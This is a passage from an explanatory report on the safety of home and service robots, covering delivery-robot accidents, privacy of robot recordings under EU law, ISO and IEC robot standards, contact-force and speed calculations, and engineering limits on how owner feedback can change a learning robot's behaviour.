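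In September 2023, a Starship delivery robot knocked down a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University. She had waited for it to pass and was walking behind it when it reversed. The campus police report by Van Buhler (2023) lists the incident as "No Crime". FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026) reports that she has since sued for compensation.

A robot can affect bystanders who aren't near it. On October 26, 2026, a Starship robot entered a crossing in Tallinn against a red light, and a city bus braked sharply and hit it. Standing passengers fell, and Tallinn's transport company said up to nine people were injured. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, gives the same number. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, Starship blamed the misread signal on night-time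 lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up.

Remote operators can cause accidents as well. Two delivery robots crashed into glass bus shelters in Chicago in March 2026, but nobody was hurt. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) reports that three sensors failed at once in Serve's robot, and that a Coco Robotics operator chose to steer the other robot through the shelter in dim light. Serve then changed its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters, and Coco gave its operators more training.

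These cases mostly point to poor perception, bad predictions, operators' decisions and missing barriers. They provide little evidence of how safe owner-taught robots will be, because few homes have one yet. The records are also incomplete. After a delivery robot hit Li Gordon-Washington in Philadelphia in May 2026, she made ten phone calls and found that the government wasn't tracking such collisions, according to Upworthy's *Uber's delivery robot hit a woman on the street*. If investigators don't record what a robot has learned since its sale, they may not recognize the first injury caused by owner feedback.

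### What the robot records, and who sees it

To keep away from a child, a robot has to sense where the child is, but it doesn't have to recognize the child or send the video to anyone. *For You, Not for Everyone* (2026) draws on a distinction by Dietrich and colleagues between sensing, interpretation and sharing. Safety mainly requires sensing. A robot could estimate a person's position, use it to choose a path and then delete the image.

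Manufacturers have a reason to keep more recordings, because footage from real homes helps them train better robots. When NEO went on sale, 1X said that owners would have to approve the recorded sessions in which a remote operator sees into their home, and that they could mark rooms as off limits and have people blurred. These controls belong to the owner. A guest may not know that someone is watching remotely, and a flatmate who was asleep when the session began has not approved it. When Tau cleans a home, a remote worker can see into it throughout the service.

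404 Media reports that Serve gave the Los Angeles police video from its robots to help convict a man who had tried to steal one. The robots' cameras could also record passers-by.

Robots can also reveal private information to bystanders. *For You, Not for Everyone* examines robot tutors that might criticize a learner within earshot of other people. At home, a companion robot that announces "time for your antidepressant" reveals the prescription to any visitor who hears it. The paper cites research on robot-assisted coaching in which people trusted the system more if it got their approval before telling a human coach about them. A drinks robot with a screen could show a private reminder instead of speaking it.

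*Is it always watching?* (2025), an interview study with 19 people in the United States, found that privacy concerns about home social robots varied widely with what the robot was doing. All the participants already used smart home devices and chatbots, so their answers probably represent future owners better than guests who would rather not be near such a device.

### The Roomba images

In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that intimate pictures taken by robot vacuums had ended up in private groups on social media. One showed a woman on a toilet, and another showed a child lying on a hallway floor. Test versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 had taken the pictures in 2020. iRobot sent images to Scale AI, a company that pays people to label training data, so that the vacuums could learn to recognize household objects. Workers in Venezuela then posted some of them online. By then, iRobot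 had shared more than two million images with Scale AI.

iRobot said that the robots were special development models that it never sold, that the people using them were employees or paid testers who had agreed to send video, and that the machines carried stickers saying they were recording. It also said that the testers were responsible for keeping anything sensitive, including children, out of view. After the story appeared, several testers told the magazine that they had felt misled and hadn't understood that people would look at the pictures. A child in a hallway had even less opportunity to understand or refuse.

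Training on customers' recordings has since become more common. In October 2024, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported that Ecovacs, a Chinese manufacturer of robot vacuums, was training its AI on photos, videos and voice recordings from customers who had joined a product improvement program. People who agree to a recording, or fail to notice one, also can't know which company will eventually hold it. Control of iRobot, for example, has changed. In January 2024, Amazon abandoned its plan to buy the company. In December 2025, iRobot filed for bankruptcy with a plan to give ownership to Picea, its main manufacturer in China.

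### How far the law protects a guest

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects anyone whose personal data an organization handles, including people who aren't its customers. But it exempts individuals who handle data for "a purely personal or household activity", so an owner who keeps the robot's recordings at home for private use usually owes guests no duties under it.

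The household exemption is narrow. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, put up a camera after attacks on his house, and it also filmed the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. In its 2014 judgment in case C-212/13, the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption didn't cover him because his camera filmed a public space. The court was interpreting the law that preceded the GDPR, but the exemption has nearly the same wording today. It probably wouldn't cover a garden robot that regularly films the pavement either. It is less clear whether it would cover a robot that films the street for a few seconds while opening the door.

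Manufacturers can't use the owner's exemption. A company that decides to train its models on home recordings becomes a *controller*, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to use personal data. It needs a legal basis for using each recorded person's data, and an owner can't consent on behalf of an adult guest. The company might instead rely on its legitimate interests, but then it has to weigh them against the guest's interests, with particular care if the guest is a child. Stricter rules apply to health data, which a robot in a care home or an older person's apartment could easily collect.

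In practice, manufacturers often leave the matter to the owner. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) examined English-language privacy policies from major brands and found that any mention of bystanders was typically in obscure disclaimers intended to make the device owner responsible. Such a disclaimer doesn't release a controller from its duties under the GDPR, but a guest who never sees it is unlikely to complain. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) found a pervasive lack of consideration for bystanders in the apps it studied, and recommended several new controls. The table compares the guest's current position in the EU with these researchers' proposals.

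| | What a guest has now in the EU | What researchers propose |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A manufacturer that is a controller must normally tell people that it is using their data | Clear notices for owners at setup, and signals that everyone present can see |
| Consent | The manufacturer may have a legal basis other than consent | A guest mode that asks people to opt in before it collects data |
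| Deletion and objection | A guest can ask the manufacturer to delete data or stop using it, subject to exceptions | A simple way for bystanders to make these requests themselves |
| Control of the device | No general right to change its settings | Limited control over data for people such as domestic workers |

A guest may struggle to use existing privacy rights. If the manufacturer can't identify the guest in a recording, it may not have to act on a request until the guest provides enough information to find the recording. Deleting the recording also doesn't remove its influence on a model already trained on it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in December 2024 that models trained on personal data are not automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge each case. In the United States, a guest's rights depend largely on the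 state.

Rights are even harder to use against an employer. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026) notes that domestic workers often work in homes with surveillance devices they have no authority over. A cleaner or care worker who has the right to object may stay silent to keep the job. A robot that stops saving and sharing video whenever someone from outside the household is present would protect these workers better than another form to fill in.

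## What safety standards require of collaborative and service robots

Designers of a robot that has to keep clear of children need to know how close it may come to them and how hard it may bump into someone. Technical standards provide some of these limits and a method for working out the rest. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes most robot standards, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes those for electrical household appliances. The standards are voluntary, although laws can give them considerable weight.

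### Listing hazards and reducing risk

The standards share a method from ISO 12100, the general machine safety standard, which is under revision according to INRS, a French workplace safety institute. The manufacturer first defines what the machine will do, where it will work, who will be nearby and how people could reasonably be expected to misuse it. It then lists the hazards, estimates the risk from each and reduces the risks that are too high. Finally, it repeats the assessment, because a fix can create a new hazard. For instance, if the drinks robot stops abruptly for a cat, it may spill the tea.

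ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft revision of the main standard for service robots, has separate clauses on the severity of an injury, its probability and the possibility of avoiding it. A robot carrying a cup of fresh tea can scald a toddler badly. A spill is unlikely on any one trip, but the robot makes several trips a day, and a toddler sitting on the floor can't move away quickly. If the owner gets the robot to go faster, all three factors can get worse, because the collision is harder, the cup is more likely to tip, and everyone has less time to react.

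The manufacturer reduces the risk in a fixed order:

1. Safe design removes the hazard or makes it smaller. The robot could have a lighter arm, or carry tea only in a cup with a lid.
2. Safeguards deal with the hazards that remain. A sensor could stop the robot when somebody comes close.
3. Information for use, such as a manual or a warning light, tells people about any risk left over.

The order matters because the later measures depend on more things going right. A lid protects a child even when the camera misses them, but a warning works only if someone reads and follows it, and a toddler will not. The 2024 draft applies the same order to most of the hazards it lists and usually adds a clause on how to check that the measures work.

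### Which standard covers which robot

A collaborative robot is an industrial robot application designed so that people can share its workspace. The word "application" matters because an arm that is safe with a soft gripper may be dangerous with a blade. Collaborative robots were expected to make up just under a tenth of industrial robot shipments in 2025, according to AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026).

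The main standard for collaborative robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and part 2 covers the finished application, from installation to decommissioning. ISO published new editions of both in February 2025, after nearly eight years of work. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the new editions state requirements for safety functions that the old ones only implied, add cybersecurity, and absorb ISO/TS 15066, a specification for collaborative robots that contained limits on physical contact.

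A manufacturer can't simply apply ISO 10218 to a home robot, even one with the same arm as an industrial robot. Part 1 of the standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), excludes uses where the public, people of all ages or adults who are not at work might have access to the robot. Its listed exclusions include service robots and consumer products.

The drinks robot falls under ISO 13482. The current edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers robots that work in close contact with people outside industry and medicine. BSI's *A guide to the British Standard for personal care robots* lists fetching drinks among these robots' tasks. The second edition covers service robots in personal and professional use. Its 2024 draft drops the clauses on robots that carry people, expands those on wearable robots, and adds requirements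 for data protection, cybersecurity and robots that use elevators.

The draft also excludes toys, medical devices, military robots, flying or water-borne robots, and anything that travels faster than 20 kilometers an hour. It leaves cleaning robots and lawn mowers to other standards and has no requirements for robots in road traffic. It applies to any robot with several intended uses if at least one of them is within its scope, so it would cover a general-purpose humanoid that both vacuums and serves tea.

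ISO registered the final draft of the second edition for approval in July 2025. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September 2026 that the edition was still unpublished, as were the four other ISO documents on humanoid and legged robots reviewed in a trade magazine's guide.

Household appliances have their own family of standards, IEC 60335. IEC 60335-2-2 covers vacuum cleaners, including robotic ones, and another part covers robotic mowers. The IEC is drafting IEC 63682 for other indoor household robots. The original proposal, BSI's *Household and similar electrical appliances*, gives as its reason that manufacturers are making more and more hand-operated appliances partly autonomous. The proposal left personal care robots to ISO 13482, so a stirring machine with an arm might fall under IEC 63682, while a robot that carries soup to the table would fall under ISO 13482.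 In North America, UL 3300 covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots.

| Standard | Robots it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots, including collaborative applications | New editions published in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots; in the second edition, service robots generally | 2014 edition current; second edition unpublished in September |
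| IEC 60335-2-2 | Household vacuum cleaners | Published |
| IEC 63682 | Other indoor household robots | Draft |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that have to balance | In preparation |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Working draft |

Machine safety standards come in three types. Type A standards, such as ISO 12100, set out general principles, type B standards cover one aspect of safety across many machines, and type C standards cover one kind of machine. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* describes ISO 25874 as type B, while ISO 13482 is type C. A type C standard takes precedence over a type B standard when they conflict, so ISO 25874, the common standard, would not override ISO 13482 where ISO 13482 sets its own rule.

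### How fast is too fast

Engineers protect people from collaborative robots mainly by making the robot slow down or stop as someone approaches, or by making it move so gently that contact does no harm. In 2016, ISO/TS 15066 set limits on contact force for each region of the body. The limit for the chest is 140 newtons if the robot pins the person against something, and 280 newtons, about the weight of a 28-kilogram load, in a brief collision where the person can recoil.

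To turn the force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents the chest, with a stiffness *k* of 25,000 newtons per meter, so it takes 250 newtons to compress it by one centimeter. The robot and the person approach each other at a relative speed *v*. At the moment of greatest compression, the spring has absorbed all the energy of that motion:

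½ *mv*² = *F*² / 2*k*

*v* = *F* / √(*mk*)

Here *F* is the force limit and *m* is the combined mass, which is always less than either mass alone because the lighter body gives way. The specification uses 40 kilograms for the chest. If the moving part of the robot's arm has an effective mass of 5 kilograms, then

*m* = (40 × 5) / (40 + 5) ≈ 4.44 kg

*v* = 280 / √(4.44 × 25,000) ≈ 0.84 m/s

This is about 3 kilometers an hour, a slow walk.

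The answer depends heavily on what hits the person. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE, gives the average weight of current humanoids as 66 kilograms. The table applies the same formula to a robot of that weight, with and without a soft covering of stiffness 5,000 newtons per meter.

| What hits the chest | Combined mass | Highest speed |
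|---|---|---|
| Arm with an effective mass of 5 kg | 4.4 kg | 0.84 m/s |
| Same arm carrying 2 kg more | 6.0 kg | 0.73 m/s |
| Whole 66 kg humanoid with a hard shell | 24.9 kg | 0.35 m/s |
| Whole 66 kg humanoid with a soft covering | 24.9 kg | 0.87 m/s |

The figures for humanoids are a worst case, because they are calculated as if the whole robot were one rigid lump. Still, they suggest that a soft covering can improve safety as much as a large cut in speed. The covering would have to be more than 5.6 centimeters thick, because a force of 280 newtons would compress it by that much. In Prather and Keller's survey, every company except 1X and Clone covers its humanoids in metal, carbon fiber or hard plastic.

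In this model the force rises in proportion to speed. Suppose the factory sets the drinks robot's 5-kilogram arm to move at 0.5 meters a second. A collision with the chest would produce about 167 newtons, well within the limit. If months of requests for quicker tea raise the speed to 1 meter a second, the same collision would produce 333 newtons. The owner could also make the robot less safe without mentioning speed, by asking it to bring the whole teapot, because two extra kilograms lower the permitted speed by more than a tenth, as the table shows.

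Keeping a distance becomes harder with speed too. Leaving out allowances for measurement error, the robot needs a separation of at least

person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance

ISO 13855, the standard on how far safeguards should be from a hazard, uses 1.6 meters a second for a walking adult. A robot that moves at 0.5 meters a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and takes 0.3 seconds to stop needs 0.77 meters of clearance. At twice the speed, braking equally hard, it needs 1.52 meters. The fixed 1-meter clearance from the earlier example would therefore be safe at the lower speed but not at the higher one.

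These limits concern bumps and bruises. A nudge far below 280 newtons can knock over a cup of tea, and the formula does not include the tea's temperature. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 comes closer to addressing burns from spilled drinks, with separate clauses on extreme temperatures and on instability while a robot carries a load.

### Children and frail people

The pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 come from a German study in which researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. The sample was reasonable for a factory, where everyone is of working age and knows the robot is there, but it provides little information about a three-year-old. Researchers would struggle to justify repeating the experiment on children.

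Adapting the formula to children by guesswork is also hard. If the effective mass of a small child's chest is 6 kilograms, the combined mass falls to 2.7 kilograms and the permitted speed rises to 1.07 meters a second. The arithmetic is correct, because a light body moves out of the way more easily, but it leaves out the risk that the child then falls and hits a coffee table. The force limit must come down as well. If a child's chest could tolerate only half as much force, the permitted speed would be 0.54 meters a second, but nobody has established that half is the right fraction. A child's chest will also differ in stiffness.

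Height also matters, because a tray level with an adult's hip is roughly level with a toddler's face. ISO/TS 15066 has no higher allowance for brief contact with the face or skull, and manufacturers are supposed to prevent such contact wherever they reasonably can. A safe speed calculated for an adult's thigh would therefore be based on the wrong body part for a toddler.

For a frail older person, the onset of pain may be the wrong measure. A healthy adult feels discomfort long before a bone breaks, but the margin is smaller for someone with osteoporosis. Someone with dementia may feel pain and be unable to report it or move away. A push that is harmless in itself can make an unsteady person fall.

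ISO has known about this gap since at least 2014, when it suggested in the introduction to ISO 13482 that future editions might include more complete figures for children, elderly people and pregnant women. In a footnote to the 2024 draft's references to ISO 13855 and another standard, ISO tells manufacturers to consider whether the data suit the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". This warning is useful to a manufacturer that would otherwise copy the 1.6 meters a second, because a child running at 2.5 meters a second would raise the required separation at the robot's original speed from 0.77 to 1.13 meters. But each manufacturer still has to find better numbers, and the footnote mentions only the robot's intended users, not everyone in the room. DIN's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026), the German version of the IEC 63682 draft, is broader and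 covers reasonably foreseeable hazards that "all persons" encounter, which would include a visiting child.

### Robots that have to balance

Cutting the power usually makes a malfunctioning robot arm or wheeled robot safe, but a two-legged robot falls over when it loses power. Prather and Keller warn that a humanoid weighing more than 60 kilograms could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person underneath it.

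A collision that reaches the contact limit of 280 newtons at the chest involves about 1.6 joules of energy. If a 66-kilogram humanoid topples and its center of mass drops by 0.7 meters, the fall releases about 450 joules, nearly 300 times as much. Much of that energy would go into the floor and the robot's joints, but even a small share could seriously injure someone.

ISO 25785-1 will cover only industrial robots that actively keep their balance. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) also describes ISO's work in this area as concerning industrial mobile robots. Until such standards exist, AgriTechTomorrow points out, those who use two-legged robots bear the risk of injury and damage from falls. In the home, the relevant standard would be ISO 13482, whose draft second edition has clauses on stability during travel, while carrying loads and after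 a collision. A manufacturer would therefore have to address stability, but would still have to work out for itself how a falling robot should protect the person next to it.

Owner feedback could make falls more likely. A two-legged robot that hurries around a corner with a full tray is less able to recover if it trips on a loose rug.

### Behavior that changes after certification

None of these standards was written mainly for robots that keep learning after they are sold. Both the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 and the 2024 draft have a clause on autonomous decisions and actions, but neither has one specifically on learning or updates. The draft divides operation into autonomous, manual, semi-autonomous and maintenance modes, with no separate mode for teaching.

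Factories treat teaching a robot as a special activity. In manual reduced-speed mode, an industrial robot may move no faster than 250 millimeters a second while a programmer stands beside it. A company called an integrator assesses the risks of the finished application, and an engineer can reassess them if someone later wants the robot to move faster or handle a different tool. At home, the owner may teach the robot while it works at full speed, and no integrator comes to assess the risks afterward. The draft's introduction acknowledges that risk varies with how people install, program, operate and maintain a robot. An owner who rates every trip is in effect programming the robot, but the draft makes the manufacturer and the supplier responsible for meeting the safety requirements.

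The general method can still cover learning if manufacturers apply it strictly. ISO limits the 2014 edition to robots that people use as intended or in ways that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. A company that advertises a robot's ability to learn can reasonably foresee that an owner will ask for faster service. It should therefore assess the behavior that feedback could produce as well as the robot's behavior when it leaves the factory.

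Accounting for changes in speed is fairly simple, because the manufacturer can test the robot at the highest speed that feedback can produce. Suppose the 5-kilogram arm passes at 0.5 meters a second, but feedback can raise its speed to 1.2, at which a collision would produce 400 newtons. If the manufacturer tested the arm at 1.2, it would fail, and the company would have to cap the speed at 0.84, make the arm lighter or add padding. An owner could then teach the robot any speed below the cap without invalidating the test.

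The approach works less well for hazards that can't be controlled by capping a single number. A robot could learn to tidy a walking frame into a corner without exceeding any limit on speed or force. The clause on autonomous decisions might cover such a mistake, and the manufacturer could follow the usual order of measures to address it, for example by restricting which objects the robot may move or requiring it to ask first. But no manufacturer can test every combination of object, room and person that an owner might teach the robot to deal with.

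The standards also require safety functions to be more reliable when they guard against greater risks. Engineers can use the failure rates of a simple speed limiter's parts to estimate how often it will fail dangerously, but they have no comparable calculation for a neural network that changes overnight. This is a good reason not to count a learned skill as a safeguard, however well it performed in the original test.

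The draft contains clauses relevant to who may change a robot's behavior, including protection against unauthorized use, control from several devices, and management of access privileges. These could support separate permissions for slowing the robot down and speeding it up. They help less when the authorized owner teaches the robot something dangerous.

The draft also leaves out robots that are already in homes, because it does not apply to robots made before its publication. A humanoid built in 2026 could receive new skills from its owner and manufacturer until 2032, and the second edition would still not cover it, since only the date of manufacture counts.

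### Criticism and the case for flexibility

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision of ISO 13482 puts off the hardest problems. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he argues that safety is not a fixed property of the machine, because the robot changes what people do and their behavior changes what the robot perceives and does next. This loop is stronger when the robot learns. For example, the owner's mother habitually pulled in her feet, which made close passes look harmless.

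Lee also objects that designers cannot make a home robot safe by limiting the conditions in which it works, as they can in a factory. Homes ordinarily have children, visitors, pets and clutter. He says the revision acknowledges hazards such as unpredictability and wrong decisions but has no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for hazards that arise when people and robots interact.

He is right about the gap, but his point about tests needs some qualification. The 2024 draft has a clause on verification and validation for most hazards, including autonomous decisions, and an annex with an example of evaluating braking distance. A manufacturer can measure braking distance in an empty hall, but it is much harder to specify a test for whether an older person will step backward when a robot approaches, or whether the robot will still behave safely after a year of her reactions. A voluntary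 standard cannot provide enforcement, so that complaint is better directed at the law.

Lee's most practical criticism is that older adults, often the main intended users, have no systematic representation in the working groups that write the standards. These groups have to decide whose way of walking counts as normal and how much risk is acceptable. More representation would not have produced the missing contact data, but it might have given the problem higher priority in the twelve years since the first edition.

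Prather and Keller's criticism focuses more on the machines. They argue that most robot standards assume a fixed base or a body that stays upright without active balancing, and that extending the existing requirements will not be enough for humanoids. They add that people tend to trust human-shaped robots too much, and that the current standard for collaborative robots, which treats contact as something to avoid or limit, doesn't cover helping an elderly person out of bed. They would prefer a shared classification of humanoids, followed by stability tests and guidance on interaction, with standards bodies dividing the work to avoid conflicting rules.

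Delivery robots raised similar concerns earlier. In 2021, Pericle Salvini, Diego Paez-Granados and Aude Billard identified gaps in the first edition of ISO 13482 for mobile robots in public spaces and called for a new standard. Researchers have given the subject little attention since. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety and fewer covered standards, cybersecurity or social questions.

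Others worry that standards could become too rigid. Prather and Keller want them to be precise enough for regulators to apply consistently but flexible enough to allow innovation. Le Fil Robotique reports that Peggy Johnson, chief executive of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, favors voluntary, industry-led standards over binding regulation. Her company has a commercial interest in rules it helps to write, but the concern about rigidity is still reasonable because standards change slowly. A detailed rule written in 2014 about how robots must detect people would have described sensors and software that few designers would choose today.

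The contact limits suggest that a standard can be flexible and still protect people. They restrict the force on a person's chest, and the manufacturer can meet that limit with a slower arm, a lighter one or a thicker covering. Because the limit applies to the result and not the design, it can remain useful through several generations of technology, provided it is set correctly for the people at risk.

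Letting a robot adjust its behavior is more dangerous when its safety limits can also change. Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* argues for replacing static definitions of risk with dynamic ones. This is reasonable, since a robot could safely move faster in an empty room than in one full of children. But if the robot estimated risk with the same learned model that its owner trains, a month of complaints about slow tea service could train it to underestimate danger. The article also proposes a "deterministic safety kernel", a part of the control system that always responds to the same input in the same way. The robot could then adjust its speed to the room, as long as feedback could not change the kernel's limits or the way it detects people.

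## Engineering limits on what feedback can change

The physical limits of a robot's body are the hardest for feedback to change, but they are the same whether the robot is touching a toddler or a cushion. Limits that depend on what the robot recognizes can be different for each, but they are less reliable, so a home robot needs both kinds.

### Light arms, weak motors and a separate speed limit

Feedback cannot make a motor stronger. Suppose the shoulder motor of the drinks robot can produce at most 20 newton-meters of torque, and the hand is half a meter from the shoulder. The hand can then press with no more than 20 / 0.5 = 40 newtons, whatever the policy has learned. The same limit restricts lifting. Forty newtons will hold up about 4 kilograms, including part of the arm's own weight, so the robot could carry tea but not a heavy casserole.

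Joints that give way under a push also help with physical safety. Sárosi lists such compliance mechanisms among recent trends in physical safety research, along with sensor-based collision avoidance and control methods that handle hardware failures and falls. But a springy arm is less precise, which is a drawback when it holds a full cup.

Weak motors limit how hard a robot presses, but a moving arm also has momentum, so the robot needs a speed limit too, preferably in a small separate controller with its own speed sensor. The learned policy can request a speed from this controller but can't rewrite it. If the controller allows 0.8 meters a second and the owner has taught the robot to prefer 1.2, an 8-meter trip takes 10 seconds instead of 6.7, even when nobody else is home. The limit also doesn't prevent the robot from tipping over a cup at low speed.

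### Stopping a robot that has to balance

When a two-legged robot has a fault, it has to keep its balance while it stops, put both feet down and lower itself before cutting its power. This makes the balance controller part of the safety system, even though engineers often train it by trial and error like any other skill. An update that improved walking could therefore weaken the emergency stop. Nguyen and colleagues give a validated walking controller as an example of a component that people should be able to lock against modification.

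Some falls will happen anyway. Nguyen and colleagues describe SafeFall, which runs a small fall predictor beside the main controller and takes over only when a fall is imminent and unavoidable. It delays the impact, spreads the force and protects the robot's vulnerable parts. Researchers tested it on a full-scale humanoid, using ropes to make it fall at 3 meters a second. But a robot that protects its camera in a fall can still land on a toddler, and one that uses its arms to break its fall will spill any drinks it is carrying. A wheeled base that stays upright without power is safer for carrying drinks, if the robot doesn't need to climb stairs.

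### A filter between the policy and the motors

Engineers can also make the speed limit depend on the distance to people with a *control barrier function*, a formula *h* that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. If *d* is the distance to the nearest person and the minimum is 0.5 meters, then

*h* = *d* − 0.5

The control barrier condition limits how fast *h* may fall:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α × *h*

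Here α is a rate that determines how quickly the robot may use up its remaining margin. If the person stands still, *h* falls at the robot's approach speed *v*, so the condition becomes

*v* ≤ α × (*d* − 0.5)

If α is 1 per second, a robot 1.0 meter from a person may approach at no more than 1 × (1.0 − 0.5) = 0.5 meters per second, whatever speed the owner prefers. The cap falls to 0.25 meters per second at 0.75 meters and to zero at the 0.5-meter boundary.

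A filter applies this condition many times a second. It takes the velocity *u* that the policy has chosen and looks for the closest one that is safe:

minimize |*u*(safe) − *u*(policy)|², subject to the barrier condition

If the policy's choice is already safe, the filter passes it on unchanged. Suppose instead that the robot is 1.0 meter from a person and the policy outputs a velocity of 1.2 meters a second, at 60 degrees to the line between them. The component toward the person is 0.6 meters a second, and the sideways component is 1.04. The filter reduces the component toward the person to 0.5 and leaves the sideways one alone, so the robot still passes at about 1.15 meters a second. The condition limits how fast the robot approaches someone but not how fast it passes them, so a robot carrying hot tea needs the separate speed limit too.

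The filter causes little inconvenience. A robot with a preferred speed of 1.2 meters a second would take about 1.2 seconds to approach the sofa from 2 meters away to a handover distance of 0.6 meters. With the filter, it takes about 2.7 seconds.

The filter depends on accurate sensing and working brakes. The table gives the highest permitted approach speed toward a person standing still.

| Measured distance | α = 1, exact sensor | α = 1, error of up to 0.2 m | α = 4, exact sensor |
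|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.3 m/s | 6.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.3 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| 0.75 m | 0.25 m/s | 0.05 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | back away at 0.2 m/s | 0 |

If the sensor can be wrong by 0.2 meters, the filter has to subtract 0.2 meters from the measured distance to the person. A poor sensor therefore makes the robot slower, and if an engineer underestimates the error, the robot can move dangerously fast near people.

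With the value in the last column, which an impatient owner might prefer, a robot moving at 2 meters a second would have to start braking at 8 meters per second squared to stay within the condition. The robot in the earlier stopping-distance example, which stops from 0.5 meters a second in 0.3 seconds, brakes at about 1.7. Hard braking can also spill a drink the robot is carrying. Ignoring sloshing, braking at 8 would raise the liquid at the front of an 8-centimeter cup by about 3.3 centimeters, compared with 2 millimeters at the 0.5 that the slower robot needs. The manufacturer has to choose α to suit the brakes and the cargo, and lock both α and the minimum distance.

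The permitted approach speed also depends on how people move. If a child walks toward the robot at 0.8 meters a second from 1.0 meter away, that speed becomes 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 meters a second, so the robot has to back away. If a wall or another person is behind it, there may be no action that satisfies every condition. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method that relaxes the constraints in such conflicts while keeping the violations as small as possible. The robot can then still act, but the original constraints are no longer guaranteed to hold. Another method predicts where a person's hand will move and widens the margin when the prediction is uncertain.

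Undetected people are the most serious gap. If the robot sees its owner 3 meters away but misses a child behind the armrest, the filter still allows it to move at 2.5 meters a second. One remedy is to treat every hidden space as if someone were in it. A robot 0.7 meters from a blind corner could then approach it at no more than 0.2 meters a second, and less if a child might run out. This would slow the robot on almost every trip through a furnished living room. Simple distance sensors are a partial alternative because they can stop the robot for any object without recognizing it, but they will also stop it for harmless objects such as curtains.

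Engineers can build the barrier into training as well. Nguyen and colleagues report that a Unitree G1 humanoid trained this way learned to climb stairs and avoid obstacles without a separate filter at runtime. This method suits a robot that stops learning when it leaves the factory. A separate filter is safer for a robot that its owner keeps teaching, because later training could erase what the robot learned earlier. The same survey describes barriers that a robot learns from examples of safe and unsafe situations. If the owner supplied those examples, a month of approving close passes could shrink the protected distance. Household feedback should therefore be able to increase the minimum distance but never reduce it.

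### Preferences as inputs with a fixed range

A robot can accept a preference as a number and refuse any value outside a range. GentleHumanoid, the control system with a force setting from 5 to 15 newtons, works in this way. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *GentleHumanoid*, control the arm with the springlike pull of impedance control, but scale the pull down when it exceeds the chosen limit:

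force used = spring force × min(1, limit / spring force)

If the spring would pull with 40 newtons and the limit is 10, the program multiplies the force by 0.25. The researchers chose the range partly for comfort. Spread over the contact area of a typical hug, 15 newtons produces a pressure of about 9 kilopascals, which is between that of a child's soft hug (below 7) and a strong one (about 18).

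Lu and colleagues then pulled on the wrist of a real Unitree G1 with a force gauge. With GentleHumanoid set to 10 newtons, the arm gave way at about that force in every posture tested. The two stiffer controllers needed more than twice as much force, and the torso moved instead of the arm, which often unbalanced the robot. GentleHumanoid also kept the forces steady when the robot hugged a misaligned mannequin. But the actual forces occasionally exceeded the limit by 1 to 3 newtons, and Lu and colleagues think precise control may require touch sensors.

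These are good results for gentle, sustained contact, but the setting is not a maximum for every kind of contact. It limits how hard the arm pulls toward its target, not the arm's momentum. By the collision formula from the safety standards, a 5-kilogram arm moving at 0.5 meters a second could still hit someone's chest with about 167 newtons. The policy also receives the limit as an input and learned in simulation to respond to it, so retraining could weaken that response. For the automatic hug, the system located the person using motion-capture markers on a hat, which most guests in a home would not have.

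Limiting each preference to a range doesn't make every combination safe. The drinks robot might safely carry a half-full cup at 0.8 meters a second and a full cup at 0.4, but spill if the owner asks for a full cup at 0.8. The manufacturer would have to test combinations of the extreme settings, or let one setting lower the limit on another.

Stored preferences need a limit too. Suppose a robot may not exceed 0.8 meters a second, but each of 40 complaints that it is too slow raises its stored target speed by 0.05, from 0.5 to 2.5. The robot stops getting faster after the sixth complaint, but the target keeps rising. If the manufacturer later fits better brakes and raises the cap to 1.2, the robot will suddenly move 50% faster without any new complaints. Applying the cap to the stored target as well prevents this.

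### Checks before an update takes effect

When an update changes a policy's weights, no single number shows what the owner has altered. Nguyen and colleagues propose judging each update before the robot adopts it. They organize the available methods into five layers:

1. A *trust region* limits how far one update can move the robot from its present state.
2. A *verification gate* tries out the update in a simulator or a learned model of the world.
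3. A *monotonicity* check rejects any update that makes a protected safety skill worse.
4. An *alignment* check compares the robot's goals with what its operator and user intend.
5. A *human envelope* lets people pause learning, return to an earlier state and lock critical parts.

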